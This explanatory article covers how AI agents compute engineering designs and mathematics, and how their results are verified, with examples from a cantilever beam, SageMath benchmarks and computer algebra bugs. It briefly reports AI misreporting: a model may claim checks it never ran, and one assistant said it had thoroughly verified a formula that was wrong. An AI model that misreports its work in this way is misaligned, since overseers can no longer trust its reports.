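# AI systems doing the mathematics of scientific and engineering design, and how their results can be checked

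## How AI design workflows compute, and what checking means

An AI design workflow turns a written requirement into a proposed design. It uses a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model selects what to compute next, and other software does most of the computing. An agent is a language model inside a second program that lets it call other software, read the output and try again. Agents now derive equations, write analysis code, build models of physical systems and propose parts, circuits and controllers.

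Most of the software that AI design workflows call, such as algebra systems, equation solvers and simulators, has been used by engineers for decades, and they know fairly well how each tool goes wrong. Engineers used to choose the equations and type them in themselves. Now the AI model writes the input, and the engineer receives a finished result. Some of that result comes from trusted software and some is text the model wrote without using that software, and the two look alike on the page.

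### From a requirement to a steel bar

A cantilever is a beam fixed at one end and free at the other, like a diving board. Suppose a customer wants a steel cantilever, one metre long and 40 mm wide, whose tip drops no more than 5 mm when it carries 500 newtons there (about the weight of a 50 kg person). The supplier stocks bars in heights at 5 mm intervals, and the designer must decide which height to order.

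The agent first turns the request into a specification, a precise statement of what the design must satisfy: length L = 1 m, width b = 0.04 m, load P = 500 N, and permitted deflection d = 0.005 m. The language model does this itself and fills in what the customer left out, such as the stiffness of steel (E, about 200 gigapascals). No tool takes part in this step, so no tool can catch an omission such as the weight of the bar, which nobody mentioned.

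Then come the equations. For a slender beam the standard theory links the curvature at each point to the bending moment there:

E·I·w″(x) = P·(L − x), with w(0) = 0 and w′(0) = 0

Here w(x) is the downward deflection at distance x from the wall, and I = b·h³/12 measures how strongly a rectangular section of width b and height h resists bending. The two conditions at x = 0 mean that the beam can neither sink nor tilt at the wall. The model picks this theory from its training or from a handbook page found by a search tool. This choice is a judgement about physics, even if it looks like recall. An error here is probably the worst in the chain, because every later tool will take the chosen theory as given.

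The algebra is a job for a computer algebra system, software such as SageMath, Mathematica or Maple that manipulates formulas and exact numbers by symbolic rules. The model writes the command. The system integrates twice, finds a tip deflection of P·L³/(3·E·I) and rearranges that for the height:

h³ ≥ 4·P·L³/(E·b·d)

This computation is exact, with no rounding, provided that the system's rules are sound for the case and the model entered the intended equation. The user gets a formula without a proof, but anyone can check it by differentiating the deflection curve twice and substituting the result into the original equation.

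With the numbers substituted, h³ must be at least 50,000 cubic millimetres, so the agent needs a cube root. The model can write the digits itself, in the same way it writes all its text, by producing one fragment after another, each a likely continuation of the text before it. The digits are often right, but there is no calculating procedure behind them that anyone could inspect. Hertz (2026) points out in *Siemens Upgrades Its AI Agent to Enable Self-Verifying Agentic AI EDA Workflows* that language models learn to produce plausible output, and that correctness is a byproduct without a guarantee. Alternatively, the model can make a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a program and its input. The surrounding software runs the program, which calculates the digits by ordinary arithmetic, and adds the output to the text that the model reads next.

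The correct root is 36.8 mm, which means ordering the 40 mm bar. If the model had written 34.8 mm on its own, the order would have been for a 35 mm bar, and the arm would have dipped 5.8 mm. This would be a silent error, one that raises no warning and leaves a plausible result.

A calculator is enough to find a cube root. For equations that no formula solves, agents call a numerical solver, which typically starts from a guess and improves it until the equations hold to within a set tolerance. The answer is approximate and applies only to one set of inputs. The usual evidence that it is correct is a small residual, the amount by which the equations fail to hold when the answer is substituted into them. For example, 36.84 is a good approximation to the cube root of 50,000 because its cube is about 49,999, whereas an answer of 34.8 must be wrong because its cube is only about 42,144.

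Since the beam formula is an idealisation, a careful workflow also runs a simulator, software that computes how a model of the object behaves. For structures it generally uses the finite element method, which divides the body into small elements and solves for values at the nodes where they join. The agent supplies the shape, material, load, support and mesh of elements. For the 40 mm bar, the tip deflection should be near 3.9 mm. LeMagIT's *Chez ANSYS, les agents IA automatisent aussi les processus de simulation* explains that mesh quality directly affects the result and that finer meshes take longer to run. Coarse meshes are therefore always tempting, but when made of simple elements they tend to make a bending beam too stiff, so the simulation underestimates its deflection. Engineers refine the mesh and check whether the answer settles, which lets them estimate the error from the mesh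 but doesn't reveal a load applied to the wrong face.

Vendors also sell surrogate models, machine-learning models that learn from past simulations and return an estimate almost at once. Ilya Tolchinsky, who leads AI products at the software company Synopsys, told LeMagIT that interpolation within well-defined design spaces works so far, but that nothing yet learns physics and applies it to a completely different design. He describes a hybrid for fluid flow in which the surrogate supplies a starting guess and the ordinary solver finishes the calculation, which he says is ten times faster. The solver still produces the final result, so a poor guess should mostly just add computing time.

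Finally the model reads the simulator's output, compares the 3.9 mm dip with the 5 mm limit and recommends the 40 mm bar. It can misread a column or report a check that it never ran. It can also be right by luck. The calculation left out the bar's own weight, which adds about 0.4 mm to the dip at the tip. The 40 mm bar still stays within the limit, but a bar machined to the "exact" minimum of 36.8 mm would dip 5.4 mm and fail.

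A reviewer can reconstruct most of this afterwards if the software keeps a trace, a record of every call with its input and output. *SimScale Polled Engineers on AI, and One in Twenty Are Scaling It* (2026) reports remarks that Todd McDevitt of Nvidia made at an industry event. He argued for explicit permissions, physics checks and typed tool calls, which can reject, for example, a word where a number belongs. He also said that people should "judge the system on its traces". A trace shows where a number came from, but it doesn't establish whether the agent gave the tool the right problem.

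### Right answers to the wrong equation

Engineers divide checking into verification and validation. Verification means checking that a computation solved its stated equations correctly, or that a design meets its stated specification. Validation means checking that the equations or model describe the real object well enough for the intended use.

Suppose the model had taken its formula from the neighbouring line of the handbook, P·L³/(48·E·I), which is for a beam supported at both ends and loaded in the middle. Such a beam is sixteen times stiffer than a cantilever. The agent solves for the height, gets 14.6 mm and orders a 15 mm bar, for which the formula gives a deflection of 4.6 mm. Verification passes at every step, because the algebra is right, cubing the root returns the correct value and the deflection is under the limit. But the bar will be bolted to a wall, and the cantilever formula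 gives a deflection of 74 mm. The stress would reach about 333 megapascals, and ordinary mild steel starts to yield at around 250, so the arm would bend permanently. Hanging a 50 kg weight on a prototype would have been a good validation test.

A finite element model would also expose this mistake if the agent described the support correctly in the simulator's input. But an agent that has misread the drawing once may well put supports at both ends in that input too, and then the formula and the simulation agree.

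Agreement between two calculations can mislead even when nobody has misread anything. In the earlier example of the correct cantilever with its 40 mm bar, the formula and the simulation both give a tip deflection of 3.9 mm, but both assume a perfectly rigid wall. If the real bracket has a rotational stiffness of 100 kilonewton-metres per radian, the load tilts it by 0.005 radians. Over a metre of arm, that adds 5 mm, so the tip dips 8.9 mm. An independent check is one that does not share the code, assumptions or data that could have caused the error. The simulation was independent of the algebra, but it shared the formula's assumption of a rigid wall, so it could not reveal this error. A claim that a check is independent should therefore state which possible mistakes it is independent of.

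### Solvers, proofs and certificates

A logic solver can deal with claims about many designs at once. It takes a list of conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or reports that none exist. If it finds values, the user can easily check them by putting them into the conditions. A report that none exist is harder to check, because the user must trust the whole search. Some of that trust can be replaced by a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple, separate program confirm the answer without repeating the search.

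Suppose the customer adds that the bar may be at most 30 mm tall, and the solver reports that no bar meets the requirements. To certify this, it is enough to show that deflection always falls as height increases and that the tallest permitted bar still deflects 9.3 mm, which exceeds the limit. Every shorter bar would deflect more, so none can pass. Certificates for industrial problems can be extremely long, but the same principle applies, and the search can be as complex and opaque as necessary provided the checker is simple.

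A proof assistant, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if a small checking program confirms every step. For the arm, it could establish that any height satisfying the inequality keeps the formula's deflection within the limit, for all positive loads, lengths, widths and stiffnesses. A thousand simulations could not establish this. Such a proof gives the strongest assurance any of these tools offers, but it covers only the statement as written, so Lean would also accept a correct proof about the beam with two supports.

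### What companies have deployed by late 2026

Synopsys makes chip-design software and owns Ansys, whose simulators are among the standard tools for modelling structures, fluids and heat. In March Synopsys (2026) announced the Ansys 2026 R1 release with what it called its first agentic engineering capabilities. One of them, Mesh Agent, helps engineers set up the mesh. A second agent checks that the physical settings are right before a simulation starts, and was in testing when LeMagIT interviewed Tolchinsky. According to the same article, engineers must still validate the set-up steps, and customers have not yet deployed the agents widely.

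In July Synopsys (2026) demonstrated a "fully autonomous" workflow for electronics cooling, which customers were evaluating. It sets up the simulation and processes the results "in a fraction of the time", but the company gave no figure. Synopsys followed this with a product line called AgentEngineer, which includes a meshing agent with a helper that writes finite element code. The most useful outside account of the line is Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. Synopsys counts more than 50 customer engagements and plans general availability for the end of 2026. Its headline speed-up, of up to fifty times, is for chip verification. The company measured it against its own workflows without the agents, and nobody independent has tested it.

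Synopsys told Tom's Hardware that its chip agents are at level 5, the top of its own autonomy scale, but that humans still set the limits and control the approval checkpoints. In June, a Synopsys engineering director showed a roadmap for simulation agents that appears to put planning and decision-making, levels 4 and 5, in 2028 or later (Pontoire, 2026, in *Séminaire NAFEMS Teratec IA et Simulation Numérique*). The chip agents may be ahead of the simulation agents, or Synopsys may apply its scale loosely. Tom's Hardware also reports that no vendor has yet described when its agents stop retrying and call an engineer, which matters more in practice. In an announcement for an event on 1–3 December, Synopsys (2026) gave new efficiency figures for its chip-verification agent but did not mention general availability.

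In July, Siemens (2026) announced "self-verifying" AI functions, developed with Nvidia, for chip and circuit board design only, to arrive in "forthcoming releases". According to All About Industries, "self-verifying" means that the agent plans and runs the work, while Siemens's established design tools still determine whether a result is correct. Engineers can follow the plan and step in. Siemens and Nvidia claim a tenfold reduction in runtime for one task, without independent benchmarks.

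Sending each decision through a deterministic tool is better than trusting the model's prose, but it is still verification, and Hertz uses the same task to show where that can fail. To characterise a library of standard circuit cells, engineers simulate each cell under many conditions and store its timing, power and noise in Liberty files. Later tools assume those files are correct, so a bad entry goes unnoticed and the timing analysis can pass a chip that will miss its timing in silicon. Siemens's agent generates and verifies these files in a single loop, which should catch a faulty simulation run. There is no obvious reason why it should catch a wrong assumption about the manufacturing process that feeds both generation and verification.

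Outside chips, Siemens describes on its blog agents that each handle a single simulation task. Orchestrating software assembles them into workflows, which engineering experts configure. JuliaHub, a smaller company, sells its Dyad 3.0 modelling system with the slogan "Spec in. Design out." But *JuliaHub Launches Agentic AI Applications for Industrial Digital Twins*, in AviationPros, reports that engineers review the process and determine which assumptions fit the customer's needs, so people still do the validation half of the job. Aviation formalizes this caution through tool qualification, the evidence a regulated industry requires before a tool's output may replace a human or other check.

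Most figures on actual use come from companies with products to sell. The largest set is in *The State of Engineering AI 2026* (2026), for which the simulation vendor SimScale commissioned a survey of 350 senior engineering leaders at firms with more than 1,000 employees. In February 2026, 80% were running AI pilots and 9% had a mature programme, up from 7% a year earlier. Agents or AI assistants were in limited use at 83% of the firms and in extensive use at 7%. The report's summary describes autonomous agents as "already" in 19% of simulation workflows, but a later page calls this only "some kind of experimentation". Of those surveyed, 87% allowed AI to make pass/fail decisions only under defined oversight.

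SimScale later polled the audience of its own event on AI agents, and the results, analyzed in *SimScale Polled Engineers on AI, and One in Twenty Are Scaling It*, were less encouraging. One in twenty respondents was moving AI from pilot to standard workflows, and 37% had not started. The company published no response counts, and people who sign up for such an event are presumably keener on AI than most, so the low numbers are more believable than the high ones. The simulation-platform vendor Rescale nevertheless says in *NAFEMS Americas 2026* (2026) that engineering agents are "already in production workflows". Some surely are, but the surveys suggest that they are few.

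Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 400 engineers and students by Omni Calculator, which runs a website of calculators and so has a stake in the matter. The survey found that 52% do quick manual calculations to check AI output and 29% consult textbooks or manuals. For the steel arm, a quick calculation would show that the 34.8 is wrong. An engineer using a handbook would spot the formula for the wrong support if they looked at the drawing beside it, but neither check would reveal the soft bracket.

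## Language models working with a computer algebra system

The steel arm was an easy case for computer algebra because the agent knew which equation to integrate. In research mathematics nobody knows in advance which command will help, so an agent has to experiment. Snopov and Magai (2026), in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, measured how much access to the computer algebra system SageMath helps. They gave 15 models 133 problems from research papers, and each model attempted every problem twice, once by reasoning alone and once with SageMath. With SageMath, the agent could make at most 15 tool calls per problem, each of which either ran a SageMath program for up to 45 seconds or searched SageMath's documentation.

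Every model solved more problems with the tools, by 9.7 percentage points on average. Kimi K2.7 gained only 1.5 points, or two problems, while Qwen 3.7-Max gained 27.8 points, rising from 42.1% to 69.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best result, rising from 67.7% to 75.2%, or from 90 problems to 100. Models that did badly without tools generally gained more, though Grok 4.3 started lower than Qwen and gained only 3.8 points.

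SageMath may not account for all of the improvement. The second condition also added documentation search, different instructions and the chance to work in many rounds, and Snopov and Magai acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects. The agents also processed between 4.5 and 99 times as much text as the same models without tools. Qwen had the 99-fold increase and the largest gain, but SageMath was running for only 4% of its solving time, so perhaps much of the gain came from thinking for longer. A third condition with the same rounds and budget but no algebra system would have helped to settle this. Much of what the agents ran was hardly algebra. Their most common operations included finding greatest common divisors and listing combinations, both of which ordinary Python can do.

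The choice of problems also favoured the tool. Snopov and Magai used language models to discard problems for which SageMath looked useless, which cut the pool from 300 to 219 before they drew their sample. The problems were also mathematical questions that supplied the definitions and had one known answer, so no agent had to work out from a drawing, for example, how many supports a beam has.

### A few calls or all fifteen

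Most runs either finished within three or four rounds or used up the whole budget. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 3.3 SageMath calls per problem. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged almost 12 and reached the limit on 90 of the 133 problems. Snopov and Magai infer that strong models reason their way to an answer and use SageMath to confirm it, while weak models search for the answer by computing. This is plausible, but the counts alone can't establish it. Every agent had instructions to prefer "targeted verification" to broad computation, so the strong models may simply have followed instructions better. A stuck model will also make more calls, whatever its method.

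The agents' programs raised 2,547 exceptions, the error messages with which Python stops when it cannot continue.

| Exception | Number | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| TypeError | 786 | Giving an operation a kind of SageMath object that it doesn't accept |
| NameError | 664 | Using a variable from an earlier call, although every call starts afresh |
| AttributeError | 426 | Calling a function that the object doesn't have |
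| SyntaxError | 336 | Breaking Python's grammar (Grok 4.3 alone did this 248 times) |
| Other | 335 | Unsuitable values, failed imports and so on |

Opus 4.7 accounted for 31 of these exceptions and DeepSeek V3.2 for 459. Snopov and Magai also calculated how often the next SageMath call succeeded after a failure, counting timeouts and crashes as failures. This recovery rate ranged from 16% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for GPT-5.5. Sonnet tended to start searches too large to finish and then retry a variant of the same search, and 41% of its calls timed out. Poor recovery evidently does little harm if the model can find the answer another way, since Sonnet still solved 66.9% of the problems, the same share as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which recovered 71% of the time.

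All of these failures produced a message that the agent could read. A worse misuse of an algebra system causes a silent error, such as the right polynomial for the wrong knot. The counts above include such a call as a success, and the recovery rate has the same weakness, because a call "succeeds" if the code runs.

The tools seem to have done harm on four problems, which at least one model solved by reasoning alone but no agent solved with SageMath. Snopov and Magai conclude that the rounds of tool use made the models lose solutions they could already find. Some of this may be luck, because each model had one attempt per condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net gain with the tools, solving seven problems it had failed without them, but it also failed three it had solved without them.

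### A knot formula from a handful of cases

Snopov and Magai followed one of GPT-5.5's successes in detail. The problem concerned torus knots, which are closed loops that wind around the surface of a doughnut. These knots wind p times one way and kp + 1 times the other, with one extra full twist added in two neighbouring strands. The task was to find formulas in p for each knot's two torsion orders, which are whole numbers derived from knot Floer homology, an algebraic structure that mathematicians attach to knots. SageMath has no command for computing either torsion order.

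The agent described the knot as a braid and used SageMath to compute its Alexander polynomial, which depends only on the knot. For knots of this kind, the gaps between the polynomial's exponents are known to determine the torsion orders. The agent's first program for extracting the gaps stopped with a TypeError, which the agent fixed. With p = 4 and k = 1, the gaps are 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 1. The largest gap was p − 1 for each p from 2 to 6, so the agent conjectured that the first torsion order is p − 1 in general.

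To find the second torsion order, which took more work, the agent built a matrix whose columns each hold two powers of a variable U, with two successive gaps as the exponents. SageMath reduced the matrix to its Smith normal form, which has entries only on the diagonal, and the highest power of U there gives the torsion order. For p from 4 to 8, the results were 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which fit (p − 2)/2 rounded down. Trials with k = 2 and k = 3, for p up to 6, gave the same values. Computations for larger p timed out or crashed, and the agent submitted both formulas.

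Both formulas are correct, but the agent's five values for the second fit other formulas equally well. One alternative is the number of ways to write p − 3 as a sum of different positive whole numbers, counting a single number as a sum. For p from 4 to 8, this also gives 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. At p = 9 it gives 4 (6, 5 + 1, 4 + 2 and 3 + 2 + 1), while the correct torsion order is 3. Nobody who knows about knots would propose this alternative, but the reason comes from knot theory, since the five values fit both formulas.

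The proof was already in the paper the problem came from, *Hyperbolic knots with arbitrarily large torsion order in knot Floer homology* (Himeno and Teragaito, 2024). Himeno and Teragaito derived the Alexander polynomial for every p and k at once, which gives the whole pattern of gaps. They then split the corresponding algebraic structure into simple pieces and showed which piece determines each torsion order. Their results also show that the second formula fails for p = 2 and p = 3, where it gives 0, a value that only an unknotted loop can have. The question asked about p ≥ 4, so the agent did not have to find where the pattern begins. The paper had been public for about eighteen months, so GPT-5.5's training data may have contained the answer.

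Small cases are much better at refuting a formula than at confirming one. In *The AI Research Assistant*, Bui-Thanh (2026) describes asking an AI assistant to check a general formula that his students had conjectured for integrating by parts n times. The assistant tried n = 3 and found that the formula failed, which was enough to refute it. When he asked for a corrected version, the assistant said it had completed a thorough verification, but the formula it gave him was missing factorials. Testing n = 1 would not have revealed the error, because 0! and 1! both equal 1. A second assistant supplied the correct formula, and Bui-Thanh checked the algebra himself.

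### Deciding whether two formulas are equal

Grading such answers is also a mathematical problem, because one correct answer can be written in many forms. In an example from *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025), the reference answer is ½√x and Mathematica's answer is e^(½(log x − 2 log 2)), which is the same function.

Snopov and Magai first graded the answers with SymPy, a Python algebra library. It subtracted the reference answer from the model's answer, simplified the difference and accepted the answer if the result was zero. SymPy accepted 39.2% of the 3,990 answers. Three language models then reviewed the rest and, by majority vote, accepted 747 of them (30.8%). Those 747 made up nearly a third of all accepted answers.

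The three judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were also among the models being tested. They were unanimous in 97.2% of cases, but models with similar training can agree on the same mistake. As a safeguard, people inspected 30% of the cases that reached the judges, and the human verdict was final. Because the judges can share mistakes, Snopov and Magai warn that small differences between models are fragile, which certainly applies to Kimi's gain of two problems.

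They also suggest that a better symbolic checker could make the judges unnecessary. It might for this set of answers, but no checker can work for every formula. This follows from a theorem in Richardson's *Some undecidable problems involving elementary functions of a real variable* (1968). The theorem covers expressions built from x, the rational numbers, π and the natural logarithm of 2, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values, which can be nested. No program can correctly determine, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all x. Two formulas are equal exactly when their difference is zero everywhere, so no program can always decide equality either.

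The sine function makes it impossible for a program to decide correctly in every case whether two expressions are equal. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, a formula about real numbers can encode the question of whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no program can answer for every equation. The encoding produces an expression u that is negative somewhere exactly when a solution exists. Since |u| − u is zero everywhere exactly when u is never negative, a program that could always decide whether |u| equals u everywhere could also decide whether any such equation has a solution.

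Richardson's theorem probably explains few of SymPy's 747 wrong rejections. It rules out one program for all expressions, and many narrower classes are manageable. For polynomials, a program only has to expand both sides and compare coefficients. SymPy mostly falls short because its simplifier has a limited stock of rules. Shalyt and colleagues found, for instance, that it could not simplify this expression, which equals 1 wherever it is defined:

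sinh(ln(Qx + √(Q²x² + 1))) / (Qx)

Substituting numbers can help here. With Q = 3 and x = 2, the logarithm is about 2.49, its hyperbolic sine is 6, and 6 divided by 6 is 1. A spot check like this needs no simplification rules, and one clear disagreement proves that two formulas differ. Shalyt and colleagues used spot checks in their grading, accepting an answer if SymPy could simplify its difference from the reference answer to zero, or if the two formulas agreed to within 0.002% at five random points. For indefinite integrals, they allowed a constant difference.

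Two formulas that agree at several test points may still differ elsewhere. The expressions 1 and 1 + e^(−20x) are nearly equal when x is at least 1, so they pass a numerical check at any five points in that range, but at x = 0 the second is twice the first. The expressions x and √(x²) are identical for positive numbers but have opposite signs for negative ones, which would matter if x were a force that can push or pull. Spot checks amount to a proof only when a theorem limits how often different formulas can agree, and GPT-5.5 had no such limit for its knots. Polynomials do have one. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points, so exact agreement at d + 1 points proves that they are the same.

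### Small changes to a solved problem

Engineers usually have to adapt a textbook formula to their own symbols and numbers, and Shalyt and colleagues designed ASyMOB to test that step. They started with 100 problems, such as integrals, limits and differential equations, and generated variants to reach a total of 35,368. Some variants add symbols. For example, integrating x²eˣ requires integration by parts, and x²e^(Fx) needs the same method plus a simple substitution. Other variants add numbers of up to ten digits, or multiply parts of the problem by expressions that equal 1, like the one with the hyperbolic sine above.

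The tested models solved an average of 74.6% of the original problems and 46.8% of the full set. More than half of the full set consists of problems with a disguised 1, which few people would pose, so the 46.8% figure exaggerates the difficulty of ordinary work. Variants with added letters are a fairer test, and strong models also do worse on them. Without running code, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 95% of the originals but 71.8% of these variants. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle variants better, but a correct textbook derivation is weak evidence that a model will solve the next variant.

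Letting the models run Python code had mixed effects. It raised GPT-4o's score on the original problems from 40% to 76%, but o4-mini's fell slightly, from 95% to 92%. Snopov and Magai found a gain for every model, but their agents had up to 15 calls, and working through examples helps with many of their problems. An ASyMOB problem is usually a single operation, so the obvious way to use the tool is to give it the whole problem. That works badly once the problem has changed. SymPy alone solved all 100 originals, partly because Shalyt and colleagues had used algebra systems to validate them, but it solved only 21.9% of the variants with a disguised 1.

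In one case, GPT-4o and Mathematica together solved an integral that GPT-4o had got wrong and Mathematica could not solve alone. The researchers told GPT-4o to simplify the integral by a substitution before using Mathematica, which then solved the simpler integral. GPT-4o had mentioned a correct substitution in its failed attempt but had not carried it out.

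## Wrong answers from algebra systems, and answers that can be checked

An agent that calls an algebra system usually accepts the result. This is mostly sensible, since the system works exactly and covers more algebra than any handbook. But algebra systems are large programs with bugs, and some bugs produce wrong answers without warning. One of the best-documented cases dates from 2013, long before anyone used a language model for algebra.

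### A determinant with two values

Durán, Pérez and Varona (2013), in *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems*, describe trying to extend a theorem about determinants. A determinant is a number computed from a square table of numbers, called a matrix. Karlin and Szegő proved in 1961 that the determinant is always positive for a certain family of matrices. The three mathematicians had conjectures about a wider family but no proof, so they used a computer to search for a counterexample, which would be a matrix with a negative determinant. They built every example from whole numbers to avoid rounding errors.

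One of the three researchers found counterexamples using Mathematica. Another tried the same cases in Maple, where they were not counterexamples. The three rechecked their own programs from scratch and concluded that one of the two systems had to be wrong. They came to suspect Mathematica when it also produced counterexamples to the 1961 theorem, and when the same program began to give different outputs for the same input.

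Their research problem was too complicated to convince anyone else, so they devised a simpler way to trigger the fault. They filled a 14 × 14 matrix with random whole numbers from −99 to 99, multiplied each column by a large power of ten (from 10^123 to 10^1412), and added small random numbers so that the entries did not all end in zeros. In one run, they used Mathematica to compute the determinant of the same matrix twice. It returned about −3.26 × 10^9768 and then −8.16 × 10^9768. Maple and SageMath both gave about 1.95 × 10^9762. Mathematica's answers were more than a million times too large in magnitude. They also had the wrong sign, which mattered more because the research was a search for negative determinants.

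The fault was in every version of Mathematica they tried from 8, released in 2010, to 9.0.1, but apparently not in 6 or 7. They reported it on 7 October 2013. Wolfram Research, which makes Mathematica, replied that there did appear to be "a serious mistake" and passed the report to its developers. Chen noted in *When a computer algebra program gives wrong answers* (2014) that version 10 still had the fault. More than a year after the report, the company announced on its forum, in the thread *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems*, that version 10.0.2 had fixed it.

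Durán and colleagues partly blame closed software, because users can't inspect the algorithms or read a list of known faults. Open code makes repairs easier to follow but doesn't prevent errors. SageMath is open and got this determinant right, but *Beyond the black box* (Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher, 2016) describes how its community fixed a fault in how SageMath computed integer determinants.

### Checking a determinant with small numbers

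A second algebra system exposed the error, but a much simpler program could have done so. It would replace every entry of the matrix with its remainder on division by a chosen prime, then compute the determinant of those remainders. If the claimed answer is correct, it and this new determinant leave the same remainder when divided by the prime. This is because a determinant needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication, and replacing numbers with their remainders before these operations doesn't change the remainder of the result.

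For example, the matrix with rows (12, 35) and (47, 58) has determinant 12·58 − 35·47 = −949. Modulo 7, the rows become (5, 0) and (5, 2), with determinant 10, which leaves remainder 3. Since −949 also leaves remainder 3, it passes the check. If someone had swapped two digits and written −994, the remainder would be 0 and the check would fail. An answer of −942 would pass, though, because it is wrong by exactly 7.

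Large random primes make such luck very unlikely. Mathematica's wrong answers differ from the true determinant by a whole number of 9,769 digits, and the check misses the error only if the chosen prime divides that difference. At most 1,085 primes above one billion can divide a number of this size, because the product of any more would be too large. There are about 47 million primes between one and two billion, so a check with one of them chosen at random misses the error less than once in 40,000 tries. With two primes chosen independently, the chance falls below one in a billion. After the first step the program handles numbers of at most about twenty digits, so the check takes very little computation.

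The size of Mathematica's two answers was also suspicious. By Hadamard's inequality, a determinant cannot exceed the product of the lengths of the matrix's columns, where a column's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a matrix built by this recipe, that product is typically around 10^9766, and both answers are hundreds of times larger.

### A formula library against two systems

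The determinant fault surfaced because three people happened to use different software. Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) made such comparisons systematically in *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions and Computer Algebra*. The Digital Library is an online reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that collects formulas for functions used throughout physics and engineering, such as Bessel functions. The researchers wrote a program to translate these formulas into Mathematica and Maple, and extracted 6,623 test cases.

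Like Shalyt and colleagues, they tried symbolic simplification first and then spot checks. Their spot checks used combinations of ten standard values and a tolerance of 0.001.

| | Mathematica | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| Cases translated | 4,713 | 4,114 |
| Confirmed by simplification | 1,235 | 1,084 |
| Confirmed by numbers only | 784 | 698 |
| Share of translated cases confirmed | 43% | 43% |

Few of the unconfirmed 57% are real errors. Some computations ran out of time. In many other cases, the library gave a condition such as "x must be positive" only in the surrounding text, which the program could not read, so the program tested values the formula was not meant to cover. Differing conventions caused further mismatches. For example, the inverse cotangent of −½ is about 2.03 in Maple and −1.11 in Mathematica. The values differ by π, and each is correct under its system's documented convention.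 An agent that derives a formula in one system and evaluates it in the other could easily get a wrong answer even though both systems work as documented.

The comparison found mistakes in the library, Maple and Mathematica. In an earlier phase of the project, the researchers had caught a wrong sign in one of the library's formulas for Legendre functions, which was also in the printed handbook. The library corrected it in 2017. Its newer errors were mostly in machine-readable labels, such as polynomials marked as Legendre functions for ten years. Maple 2016 simplified the nth derivative of e^(z²)·erfc(z) to 0, where erfc is a standard function from statistics. Substituting n = 0 and z = 0 shows that this is wrong, because the 0th derivative is the function itself, which equals 1 at z = 0. Mathematica correctly returned 0 for the difference between two formulas when the inputs were 3/2, but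 crashed when they were 1.5. That fault had been there since 2016, and the company fixed it in 2020.

A spot check could easily miss another of Mathematica's errors. With an option set to suppress conditions on the answer, Mathematica evaluated the integral of e^(−t)/t from z to infinity as the correct function plus ln z. The extra term is zero at z = 1, so the result there is correct, but at z = 2 it is 0.74 instead of 0.05. Greiner-Petter and colleagues had left 1 out of their test values for a different reason, which was that many functions behave irregularly there.

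Their translator also produced a false success. A formula in the library defines the second derivative of f as the derivative of the first derivative. The translator treated f as a variable that does not depend on x, so both sides became 0 and the test passed. An agent that writes both a computation and its check risks the same kind of false success.

### Bug hunting with agents

Faults in SymPy matter more now that researchers use it to select language models' training data as well as to grade their answers. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), for example, one model generates an integrand and its antiderivative, and SymPy checks the pair before a second model trains on it. If SymPy wrongly accepts a pair, the second model trains on a wrong antiderivative.

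In June 2026 Ernest Ryu, a professor of applied mathematics at UCLA, told SymPy's developers that he and his students had audited parts of the library with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ryu (2026) wrote in *AI-assisted SymPy audit* that they were surprised to find many relatively simple correctness errors, and that people had verified each one. One developer replied that SymPy already had 4,690 open issues, which can include crashes and requests as well as wrong answers. Another thought that many of the findings were probably known, and said that AI-written code changes were arriving faster than anyone could review them, so most changes from newcomers got no reply.

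Three months earlier another researcher had apologised to the same developers for how he had sent them reports from automated testing. In *Intent and transparency about my research on automated regression testing*, Fu (2026) promised to submit only issues that real developers had confirmed. Agents have evidently made it easy to find faults in SymPy, but people still have to confirm and fix them, and too few are available to do so. Algebra systems today therefore probably contain some known faults that nobody has repaired.

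### An antiderivative with a jump

Definite integrals can go wrong even when every formula is right. Take the integral of 1/(2 + cos x) from 0 to 2π. The standard substitution is t = tan(x/2), which gives cos x = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²) and dx = 2dt/(1 + t²). The problem becomes the integral of 2/(3 + t²), and the antiderivative, written in terms of x again, is

F(x) = (2/√3)·arctan(tan(x/2)/√3)

Differentiating F gives 1/(2 + cos x) wherever F has a value. The textbook method is to subtract F at the lower limit from F at the upper limit. Since tan 0 and tan π are both 0, F is 0 at both limits, so this method gives 0 for the integral.

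This is impossible because the cosine lies between −1 and 1. The integrand therefore lies between 1/3 and 1, and its integral over an interval of length 2π must lie between 2.09 and 6.28.

F is discontinuous at x = π. As x approaches π from below, tan(x/2) grows without limit and F rises towards π/√3, about 1.81. Just beyond π the tangent is large and negative, and F starts again from −π/√3. Subtracting the endpoint values of F gives the integral only if F is continuous over the whole interval, and here the result wrongly includes the drop of 2π/√3. Splitting the interval at π avoids this. Each half contributes π/√3, so the integral is 2π/√3, or about 3.63.

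Checking the derivative at random points would almost certainly not reveal the problem, because the formula fails only at π. Another antiderivative, x/√3 − (2/√3)·arctan(sin x/(2 + √3 + cos x)), has the same derivative but no jump, so it gives the right integral.

A rough numerical integration does catch the error. The integrand at 0, π/2, π and 3π/2 is 1/3, 1/2, 1 and 1/2, which averages 7/12. Multiplying by 2π gives 3.67, about 1% too high but far from 0. Four points are enough here because the function is smooth and repeats every 2π, but a function with a narrow spike would need many more.

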